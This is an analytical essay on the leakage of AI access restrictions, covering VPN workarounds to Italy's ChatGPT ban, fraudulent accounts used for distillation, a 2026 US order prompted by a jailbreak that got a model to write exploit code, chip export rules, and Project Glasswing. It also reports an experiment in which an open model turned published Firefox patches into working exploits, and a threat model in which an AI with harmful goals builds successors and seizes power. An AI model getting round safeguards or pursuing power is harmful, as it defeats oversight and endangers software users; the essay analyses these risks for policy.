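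Italian output reportedly fell by around 50 per cent in the first two working days of the ban and then recovered. That figure covers only developers who list an employer or other organisation in their profile. It measures their chance of publishing a release, a version of a program that others can install, on a given day. The ban lowered that chance by 1.2 percentage points from its normal 2.4 per cent. The sample has about 960 such Italians, so about 12 fewer people published a release each day. Their total activity on the site did not measurably change, and developers without an affiliation showed no effect. The fall in releases was the only statistically significant result among the eight comparisons for those two days, so random variation may explain part of it.

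Many Italians looked for a way round the ban. A virtual private network (VPN) sends a user's traffic through a computer in another country, so that the user appears to be there. On the first working day of the ban, Italian searches about VPNs were 52 points higher, on a 100-point scale, than expected from trends in other EU countries. The difference faded over the next three days. Use of Tor bridges, which are unlisted entry points to a network that hides users' locations, rose by about a tenth over the week.

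Kreitmeir and Raschky conclude that Italians lost a couple of days finding a workaround and then carried on. This is plausible, but they didn't observe anyone using ChatGPT through a VPN. Some developers may have switched tools instead. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) points out that GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that also ran on OpenAI's technology, remained available in Italy.

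Later work on the same ban found a smaller disruption. *Beyond Code* (2025) estimates that Italian developers' productivity fell by 8.7 per cent immediately after the ban, but says this probably understates the effect of losing ChatGPT, because some users evaded the ban. If a share c of users kept their access through a VPN, the measured fall is (1 − c) times the fall among those who lost access. If a third of users had evaded the ban, the fall among those who lost access would be about 13 per cent.

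The same c is roughly the leakage rate of Italy's ban, because a VPN would not have helped if every country had blocked ChatGPT. Nobody has measured c. Americans had to drive to another county to escape a stay-at-home order, while Italians could connect through a country without a ban in a few minutes from their desks.

### Keeping foreigners out

OpenAI does not allow access to ChatGPT from several countries, including China, Russia and Iran. At first, new users needed an internet address and a phone number from a permitted country. Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024), in *Where there's a will there's a way*, tested whether these restrictions stopped scientists from using ChatGPT. Early versions of ChatGPT overused certain words, such as "delve", so the researchers trained a classifier to tell original abstracts from ones that ChatGPT had polished. They then applied it to preprints, papers that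 scientists post online before peer review.

By August 2023 the classifier was flagging about 22 per cent of preprints from China and 11 per cent from countries where ChatGPT was legal. The gap appeared before Baidu's Ernie Bot, the first major Chinese alternative, opened to the public at the end of that month. In the ten weeks after ChatGPT's release, when it had no major competitor, use did not differ significantly between the two groups of countries.

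The restriction could still have reduced Chinese use if demand was much higher in China, where scientists have more to gain from help with English. To check this, Bao and colleagues compared only Asian countries where English is not an official language. Use was still about 2 percentage points higher in the countries where OpenAI did not allow access. But more than four-fifths of the preprints from restricted countries came from China, so the result depends heavily on whether demand in China was similar to demand in places like South Korea. The classifier also detects only help with writing abstracts, and scientists may be better than most people at finding workarounds.

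Bao and colleagues describe a market in accounts, phone numbers and proxy servers that appeared soon after ChatGPT's release. Polishing an abstract takes only a request or two, so a scientist could have borrowed someone else's account. By 2026 far heavier users were also getting around restrictions. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, but the Chinese companies it accused of distillation reached the model through thousands of fraudulent accounts.

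### The June 2026 order

The US government went further with its order of 12 June 2026, which barred all foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order covered even Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. An internet address indicates a user's rough location but not their citizenship. The company therefore shut off both models for everyone, including Americans.

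The government did not publish the order, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Anthropic says the disputed jailbreak behind the order came from a report by Amazon researchers. Fable 5 had found flaws for the researchers that weaker models could also find, and had written code showing how to exploit one. Every other model Anthropic tested could write the same code, including its own small model Haiku 4.5. Foreigners could therefore get that particular ability elsewhere despite the order. Officials may have feared that the jailbreak would also unlock more dangerous abilities, and Anthropic's comparison could not rule that out.

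| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected defenders |
| 12 June | The government bars foreign nationals, and Anthropic withdraws both models |
| Within days of the order | Z.ai's open-weights model GLM-5.2 becomes available |
| 26 June | The government lets some US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 26 June | OpenAI opens GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners |
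| 30 June | The government lifts the controls on Anthropic's models |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 worldwide |
| 9 July | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to the public |

Z.ai must have started training GLM-5.2 well before 12 June, since training such a model takes far longer than a few days, so the order did not cause its release. But the timing shows how little a government controls the alternatives to the models it restricts. While officials were debating how to bring Anthropic's models back, Axios reported that GLM-5.2 was winning praise in Silicon Valley for matching models like Claude Opus 4.8 at agentic work. Anyone abroad could download it, and Anthropic's older models remained on sale.

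With GPT-5.6, the US government instead asked OpenAI to give access first to a few vetted partners. A company can check a short list of approved customers far more easily than the nationality of everyone who logs in. But a short list also excludes nearly all of the country's own residents.

Both restrictions lasted less than three weeks, so neither can have delayed foreign access by longer than that. The order did bring a lasting change to Fable 5. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99 per cent of the time, though it also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. A less welcome effect is that foreign customers now know they can lose a model in a single evening. A business that keeps a Chinese open model ready as a backup will switch faster next time.

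### Open weights and the federal framework

The federal system for reviewing new models leaves out the alternatives that matter most abroad. It is based on an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June. The order relies on voluntary cooperation and disclaims any power to require licences for developing or distributing models, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, notes that the administration reportedly finished the resulting framework in early August but declined to make it public.

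Accounts of what the framework covers therefore come from people who attended briefings. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework applies only to closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. According to the same report, the framework also states that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models after release. Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026) reports that on 4 August officials told AI companies they were considering whether to include open-weights models.

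Some experts quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) think the exemption for open models could give Chinese competitors an advantage. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution noted that the best open models are very often the best Chinese models. Ending the exemption would not help much, though, because Chinese companies have little reason to volunteer their models for review in Washington. It would mainly affect American developers of open models, and could leave foreign developers with less competition.

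### Comparing AI with carbon leakage

Economists have long studied a similar problem in climate policy. When one country makes companies pay for their carbon emissions, some production moves to countries that don't. The country also burns less coal and oil, which lowers world prices and encourages others to burn more. The carbon leakage rate compares the two changes:

carbon leakage rate = rise in emissions abroad / fall in emissions at home

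If a country cuts its emissions by 100 tonnes and emissions elsewhere rise by 14 tonnes as a result, the leakage rate is 14 per cent.

That matches the average in Frédéric Branger and Philippe Quirion's review of 25 studies, *Would Border Carbon Adjustments Prevent Carbon Leakage and Heavy Industry Competitiveness Losses?* (2014). Most estimates were between 5 and 25 per cent, and the average fell to 6 per cent if the country also charged importers for the carbon in their goods. These figures come mainly from economic models. *Does the EU ETS Cause Carbon Leakage in European Manufacturing?* (2019), by Helene Naegele and Aleksandar Zaklan, found no evidence of leakage in trade data, but carbon prices were low in the years it covered and companies received many permits free.

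The leakage rate can be much higher under other assumptions. In *Climate Change Policy, Market Structure, and Carbon Leakage* (2005), Mustafa Babiker modelled energy-intensive industries that could relocate and whose products were interchangeable across countries. The rate reached 130 per cent, so the policy raised world emissions. All these estimates predate the EU's carbon charge on imports of steel, cement and some other goods, which took effect in January 2026.

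This kind of displacement is a better model for AI access than infection is. If a steelmaker raises its prices, a customer may import steel, pay more or use less, but one customer who imports does not cause three others to do so. Similarly, someone who loses access to a model can switch to a foreign one, make do with an older one or give up. The number of people who switch cannot exceed the number who lost access, whereas an infection that crosses a border can keep spreading until it runs out of people to infect.

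AI could leak more than steel does. A foreign steelmaker may need years to build a plant and must then ship heavy goods across an ocean, while a foreign developer's open model is available for download everywhere at once. But AI could also leak less, because foreign steel is usually about as good as domestic steel, while a foreign AI model may be months behind, leaving people who need the strongest abilities with nothing to switch to. When people do switch, the harm per user may fall if the foreign model is weaker or rise if it has fewer safeguards. A rise could push the leakage rate above 1, as in Babiker's model.

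The carbon rate measures only emissions that moved abroad, not those that were there all along, so it is lower than the leakage rate defined for AI. Let f be the share of the harm that foreign models cause before country A restricts its own, and d the share of the remaining harm that moves to foreign models afterwards. If a universal restriction would prevent all the harm, then

Leakage = f + (1 − f) × d

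If f is 0.2 and d is 0.14, the leakage rate is about 0.31. Nearly a third of the possible benefit is therefore lost, even though a climate economist would consider a displacement rate of 14 per cent moderate. The displacement rate also changes over time. It may be close to zero while A's developers have a clear lead, then jump when a foreign developer publishes an equivalent.

### Restricting chips instead of use

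Chips that train frontier models are easier to restrict than use of the models, because the supply of chips depends on a few companies. Use of the models crosses borders in a huge number of separate requests, and a VPN or a resold account can hide where each one comes from. Chips are much easier to find. Each one costs tens of thousands of dollars, and a large training run needs thousands of them in buildings that use as much electricity as a town. Nobody can copy a chip by downloading it, and two customers can't both use its full capacity at the same time.

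The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent American chips in data centres in other countries. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop companies from using remote computing to get round the limits on physical shipments, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

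Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains that the rule requires a licence from anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips knowing that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. A subsidiary elsewhere counts if its ultimate parent is in one of those places. The rule applies worldwide, including to American chips inside foreign-made equipment. Washington can therefore regulate a deal between a Malaysian data centre and a Chinese customer, but it has no comparable power over an Italian who downloads a Chinese model.

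"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP) in one data centre or a group of linked ones. A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, can do about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours on a similar chip to train its V3 model in 2024, which would take 760 chips about five months. Leading models now need far more computing than V3 did.

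A company could try to stay under the threshold by renting several hundred chips in each of many unconnected data centres. This would be awkward for a large training run, because the chips have to exchange data constantly, but easier for generating training examples or answering users' requests. A customer could also hide its parent company, since the licence requirement depends on what the supplier knows. To make diversion harder, the rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many US-owned buyers. Data centres that already serve the affected companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

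The same rule formally abolishes an export category for AI model weights. The Biden administration created the category in January 2025, and the Trump administration said in May that it would not enforce it. The government has tightened controls on chips but dropped the category for weights, which are easier to move secretly because they fit on a portable drive.

### What a shortage of chips might do

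The Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer if it loses all overseas computing power, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). This is Moonshot's worst case, and the rule, which was a week old at the time, may not cut off all its access.

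Doubling the interval between Moonshot's releases, say from six months to a year, would add about three months to its average lag rather than double it. The average age of its newest model would rise from three months to six. This assumes each new model is as close to the frontier on release as before. With less computing power it might well be further behind, and then the lag would grow by more than three months.

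Z.ai is also behind schedule on GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters that it had planned to release in November, according to The Business Times. One anonymous source attributed the delay partly to American companies' better safeguards against distillation, and thought the chip rule could postpone the release to early 2027 or later. If the source is right, Chinese developers depend on American models more than sceptics about distillation believe. Z.ai meanwhile released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets the model perform as well as ones with 2 to 3 trillion, so a shortage of chips may partly push developers to use them more efficiently.

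Limits on chips have an advantage over one developer's restraint because they can slow several rivals at once. A shortage affects every company that rents from the same data centres. It has much less effect on companies with enough Chinese-made chips, and the longer it lasts, the more reason China has to make better chips.

Some carbon leakage happens because fuel prices fall, and something similar may happen with chips. Asian data centres were looking in November for American clients to replace Chinese demand, and the price of renting Nvidia's B300 chip fell by 7 per cent in under a month, to $7.19 an hour. The rule may not have caused the fall. Even if it did, cheaper chips for other customers would not defeat the rule's purpose, whereas cheaper oil directly increases the emissions that a carbon price is meant to prevent.

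### Bringing the other countries in

Leakage would end if every country agreed to restrict access. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out a plan to seek a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use.

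The G20 is a sensible place to try this because its members include the United States and China, where nearly all frontier developers are based. If both governments enforced an agreement, few suppliers would fall outside it. But oversight and disclosure don't by themselves limit who can use a model or whether a company can publish its weights. A developer could report every risk it found in a model and still release the model to everyone. Independent checks would be more effective if countries also agreed to hold back models that failed. Even then, an agreement could affect only future models, since nobody can recall GLM-5.3.

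Each country would also be tempted to stay out of an agreement and serve the customers that the others turned away. *Climate Clubs* (2015), by the economist William Nordhaus, proposes a remedy for the same temptation in climate policy. Countries in the club would cut their emissions and put a tariff on imports from countries outside it, so that joining cost less than staying out. Access to advanced chips could serve the same purpose in an agreement on AI if members could buy them freely and others needed a licence. This would give smaller countries a strong reason to join, but it would work less well on China, which already faces chip restrictions and would want them lifted before it accepted limits on its open models.

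Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Britain would then avoid restricting AI alone, but it would go years without a dedicated AI law if the G20 negotiations took that long.

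## What the delay is worth

Holding back a dangerous capability for a few months does lasting good only if people use those months to protect themselves. In the two-country epidemic they can't, and nearly all of A's residents are still susceptible when the cap ends. Delay is more promising for software, because a fix permanently removes a flaw from every computer that installs it. Defenders who get a strong hacking model months before attackers can use it to find and fix flaws that attackers would otherwise exploit.

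### How fixing changes the value of a head start

Suppose a new model can find a certain number of flaws, and defenders who have it remove half of the remaining exposure every h months. Attackers cause harm in proportion to the exposure that is left. If they get the model on the same day as the defenders, they can exploit everything from the start. If they have to wait L months, they miss the period when there is most to attack, and the share of the total harm that still occurs is

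2^(−L/h)

The table uses a head start of five months, roughly the time between the Mythos Preview announcement and the release of GLM-5.3's weights.

| Time to remove half the exposure | Share of total harm prevented |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 97% |
| 5 months | 50% |
| 24 months | 13% |
| Never | 0% |

If everyone switches to the open model, and a universal restriction would have prevented all the harm, the share of harm that still occurs is also the long-run leakage rate. Without fixes, that rate approaches 1 over time. If exposure halves every five months, the rate settles at 0.5.

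The formula probably overstates the value of the head start slightly. It assumes that defenders work equally fast whether or not attackers have the model, but they would presumably work faster if attackers had it. It also leaves out the new flaws that programmers add in the meantime.

### Project Glasswing's results

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, reports that after a month the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in their own software. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic did not say how many of the 10,000 flaws the partners had fixed in total.

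There are better figures for open-source software, which Anthropic scanned itself. A public dashboard from Anthropic (2026) gave these counts on 2 November:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

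The maintainers of open-source projects, who are often volunteers, had patched 12 per cent of the flaws reported to them. Some of the rest may be false alarms, since Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an outside review. Anthropic had yet to report thousands of flaws that reviewers had confirmed.

The bottleneck is human labour. By May, some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write patches. According to Anthropic, a serious bug took two weeks to patch on average, but that average presumably covers only bugs already patched. Companies fixed their own code much faster, patching over 2,100 flaws in three weeks with Claude Opus 4.7, a model anyone could buy. Who is responsible for the code may therefore matter more than who has the strongest model.

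Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, checked these numbers for the security company VulnCheck around the start of September, just after GLM-5.3's weights were due. The dashboard then listed 421 patched flaws, but Anthropic's detailed ledger listed only 202. Of the flaws that both Claude and maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5 per cent high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3 per cent that way. If the partners' count of 10,000 also relied on Claude's ratings, it is probably too high.

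In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Schneier earlier found it suspicious that almost none of the flaws had patches and that Anthropic would not release details. Anthropic said that publishing details before users had updated would help attackers, and that maintainers were still early in the customary 90 days for fixing a flaw. That explanation was reasonable in May, but it does not account for unpatched flaws that Anthropic reported before August.

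The dashboard's count of patches rose from 421 to 629 in about two months, or roughly 100 a month. At that pace, maintainers would need almost two years to patch half of the outstanding reports, and by the formula, a five-month head start would prevent only about 13 per cent of the harm. The real share could well be higher, because maintainers probably patch the worst flaws first and some reports describe trivial ones.

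### When a fix helps attackers first

Finding a flaw protects users only after someone confirms it, writes a fix, tests it and publishes it, and the users install it. Until then, they are as exposed as before, and possibly more so once the fix is published, because it can show attackers where the flaw is. Security researchers call the time between a fix's publication and its arrival on users' devices the patch gap.

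Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, describe an Epoch AI experiment in which GLM-5.3 had access to fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to Firefox users. The model compromised all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, for about $1,000 of computing each and within two days. Similar attempts on Google Chrome failed after about $100,000.

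The $1,000 excludes the cost of preparing the experiment. The team spent over $100,000 on Firefox in total, so a newcomer could not count on the same result for $1,000. The attacks on the latest versions also relied on a separate flaw that Mozilla didn't know about. Mozilla fixed it on 27 October after the team reported it, which should make such attacks harder. The failure on Chrome is only mildly reassuring, since a stronger open model might succeed.

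Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* points out that Firefox is also close to the best case for defenders, because it downloads updates by itself and needs only a restart to install them. Firefox and Chrome now both release weekly updates. If a fix becomes public just after one update, and an attacker needs two days to turn it into an exploit, users are exposed for the five days until the next update. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship.

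Barnes (2026) notes in *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure* that fixes reach servers more slowly than browsers. Attackers can be much quicker. In September they began exploiting a flaw in GitLab, a platform for storing and managing code, one day after its disclosure, according to Arghire (2026) in *GitLab Vulnerability Exploited One Day After Disclosure*. Administrators can also still be exposed after installing an update. The maintainers of Alpine Linux upgraded GitLab on their server, but the underlying flaw was in Ruby, the programming language GitLab runs on, and remained open. They learned this after someone tried to exploit it, according to The Hacker News' *Attacker Tried to Exploit Alpine Linux’s GitLab via CVSS 10.0 Flaw* (2026).

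Each fix from a programme like Glasswing therefore protects the people who install it, but may also give attackers with a capable open model a way to target those who haven't.

### The October 2026 disclosures

In October 2026 a wave of serious software flaws became public within days of each other. The most widespread were two in PHP, the programming language behind roughly 70 per cent of websites. They could let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. According to The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), a PHP developer saw the first signs of one of them in 2024. At the time, nobody knew how to exploit it, and the security team could not agree on a fix that wouldn't break other software.

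The security firm Calif began an audit of PHP on 30 July and reported a working attack on 11 August. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying problem that day. The PHP team then made it their top priority, but the fix came out only on 21 October, 71 days after the reports. Details of the problem had leaked the day before, and several security companies saw attempted attacks before the patches were available (Arghire 2026, *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors*). The British government took 32 services offline, mostly as a precaution (Dowling 2026, *PHP2Shell was exploited before the patch shipped*).

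In the same week, GitLab disclosed a flaw of the highest possible severity in self-hosted versions of its software going back 12 years (The Hacker News, *Critical GitLab Flaw (CVSS 10.0) Could Allow Unauthenticated RCE*, 2026). GitLab had already fixed the version it hosts itself, so only customers running their own servers had to act. In November, PHP's maintainers patched seven more critical flaws, one of them left by an incomplete October fix (Arghire, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*, 2026).

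Researchers found the PHP flaws with closed models, not open ones. Calif used GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*. The security company Wiz found both flaws independently, and Silcock (2026), in *Is this the new cyber normal?*, names Google's Gemini 4 Argon as the other model involved. According to Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, OpenAI said that frontier AI had found the flaws before attackers did. Attackers may have used open models once the details leaked, but a server's log of an attempted attack doesn't show which model, if any, helped to write the attack.

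The October wave is mostly evidence of what defenders can find with closed models. The rise in disclosed flaws doesn't show that harm increased, and many of these flaws had existed for years. The Firefox experiment shows that an open model can build working attacks cheaply, but not that attackers have used one to cause harm. Measuring the harm from open models would require counting successful attacks before and after their release and identifying which ones depended on an open model.

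### The dispute over open release

In its May update, Anthropic predicted that if a company released a model like Mythos Preview without strong safeguards, exploiting flawed software would soon become far cheaper and easier for almost anyone. Anthropic later judged GLM-5.3 to be such a model. In June, Saxe argued in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that open weights also remove a risk for criminals, since developers of closed models keep logs that could later expose their methods and targets. Saxe nevertheless opposed withholding Mythos, because defenders needed the best models and Anthropic could watch for misuse.

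Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, was less worried. A few weeks before the October disclosures, Lambert argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had accidentally become an open model in April. On this view, attacks would have accelerated, but the level of risk would not have changed suddenly. Lambert's evidence was that GLM-5.3 had reached a similar level to Mythos, and little had visibly changed more than a month after its release.

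On 30 October, in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by this but was "nervous about it". Lambert conceded that "fine" was perhaps the wrong word for an expensive, forced change in how the industry handles software. Lambert also gave more credit to people who had predicted a period of instability. But finding an exploit is only one step in an attack. In the Firefox case, the attacker would still have to get people to visit a malicious website.

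Lambert originally judged what would have happened in April by what happened after August, but defenders had spent the months between using Mythos Preview to fix flaws. Some of the calm in September may therefore have resulted from the restriction that Lambert considered unnecessary. Maintainers had patched only a few hundred of the open-source flaws by then, though, so the head start can explain only a small part of the calm for that software. A month is also a short time to look for damage, since victims often discover a break-in much later.

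### The case for using the interval

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner argues that restrictions should give defenders time to prepare instead of trying to permanently stop a capability from spreading. She notes that the cost of reaching any fixed level of ability falls quickly once somebody has reached it. A government that wanted to keep that ability from everyone would have to monitor ever smaller computers and more people, so the restriction would become more invasive and less effective each year.

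Toner calls the time before a capability spreads an "adaptation buffer". Governments and companies could use it to train the operators of critical infrastructure, build new defensive tools and plan for recovery from large attacks. They could lengthen the buffer by delaying open releases somewhat, or by forecasting dangerous capabilities earlier. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) makes a related case for reducing the harm from a capability however far it has already spread. Lawfare's call for governments to put cybersecurity ahead of restrictions fits this approach.

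Glasswing partly supports Toner's argument. Defenders used the interval, and they removed hundreds of flaws from Firefox. But it lasted only a few months, and most open-source maintainers could not keep up with the reports. Toner allows for this, warning that the buffer may be too short or the necessary changes too hard.

The formula suggests that extra effort would help most if it went into faster fixes. The share of harm prevented depends only on L/h, so halving the time that fixes take would prevent as much harm as doubling the delay. With a five-month delay and two years to remove half the exposure, either change would raise that share from 13 to 25 per cent. A developer can't make its rivals wait another five months, but it can pay for more people to write and test patches. By the same formula, Z.ai's two-week hold on GLM-5.3's weights would prevent little more than 1 per cent of the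 harm.

### The case against delaying public release

Delay can also do harm unrelated to hackers. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a July 2026 post from AI Futures, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, recommends against delaying a model's public release unless the developer also slows development and its own internal use.

The post's main concern is that an AI system, or a small group of people who control one, could seize power. A company can use a new model internally to do AI research and build its successor before the public has seen either. If the first model has harmful goals or serves only a few people, it could build a successor that does the same. By the time anyone considers releasing that successor, it may be too late to intervene. A delay that applies only to the public does not restrict this internal use, and while it lasts, outside researchers and most officials know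 only older, weaker models. Anthropic's staff were using an early version of Mythos on 24 February, six weeks before the company announced it.

The post concedes that a delay probably reduces misuse in the short term, and that public models speed up other companies' AI research, including through distillation. It calls this speedup plausibly the biggest drawback of releasing them. But it describes the catastrophic risk from Mythos-level models as quite low, and tentatively concludes that Anthropic should have released Mythos soon after training it.

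This argument is stronger against withholding a whole model than against withholding one ability. Fable 5's safeguards, for example, still let anyone see how capable the underlying model was at most other work. Outsiders cannot study everything the model can do, so some of the benefits the post argues for are lost, but the gap in public understanding narrows without giving attackers the withheld ability.

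The prediction about a seizure of power is also much harder to test than a count of patches. It depends on AI systems taking over most AI research, on some of them having dangerous goals, and on public access leading governments to act sooner, which nobody has measured. But if the prediction is right, losing the chance to notice a far larger danger would outweigh a few months' protection from hackers.

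Toner and the AI Futures post mostly address different risks. Toner explicitly leaves out the risk of AI systems escaping human control and is less confident that adaptation would work against it. A government could act on both arguments by using short delays against particular kinds of misuse and separately limiting how companies use their strongest models internally.

### Why biology is different

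The human body can't be updated like software. Toner offers a non-specialist's sketch of defences against biological attacks, including screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, monitoring for outbreaks, and developing vaccines and antiviral drugs that work against many pathogens. Governments could introduce screening fairly quickly, but broad vaccines and the factories to make them may take many years.

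By the earlier formula, if removing half the exposure took five years, a five-month head start would prevent only about 6 per cent of the harm, and a two-year head start about 24 per cent. The formula also fits biology less well, because it adds up many separate attacks. A single successful biological attack could start an epidemic with an R above 1, which would keep growing without further use of the model. Giving fewer people access might make an attack less likely, but it would not make the resulting epidemic smaller.

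The case for restricting access is stronger in biology, even though a short delay achieves less there. The AI Futures post suggests that attackers probably have a greater advantage in biology than in hacking, but that refusing dangerous biology requests does less harm to defenders. A security team often needs a working exploit to test its own systems, whereas a hospital preparing for a pandemic rarely needs instructions for making a pathogen. A developer could therefore refuse dangerous biology requests indefinitely without hindering much defensive work.

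Open weights weaken this option because users can often remove the refusals with further training. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did. DNA screening has a similar weakness, since a buyer refused by one supplier can try another that doesn't screen.

Waiting for an open model to reach a dangerous level would leave too little time to build these defences. Toner judged in early 2025 that the interval had already begun for biology, because OpenAI had reported its models were close to helping novices create known biological threats.
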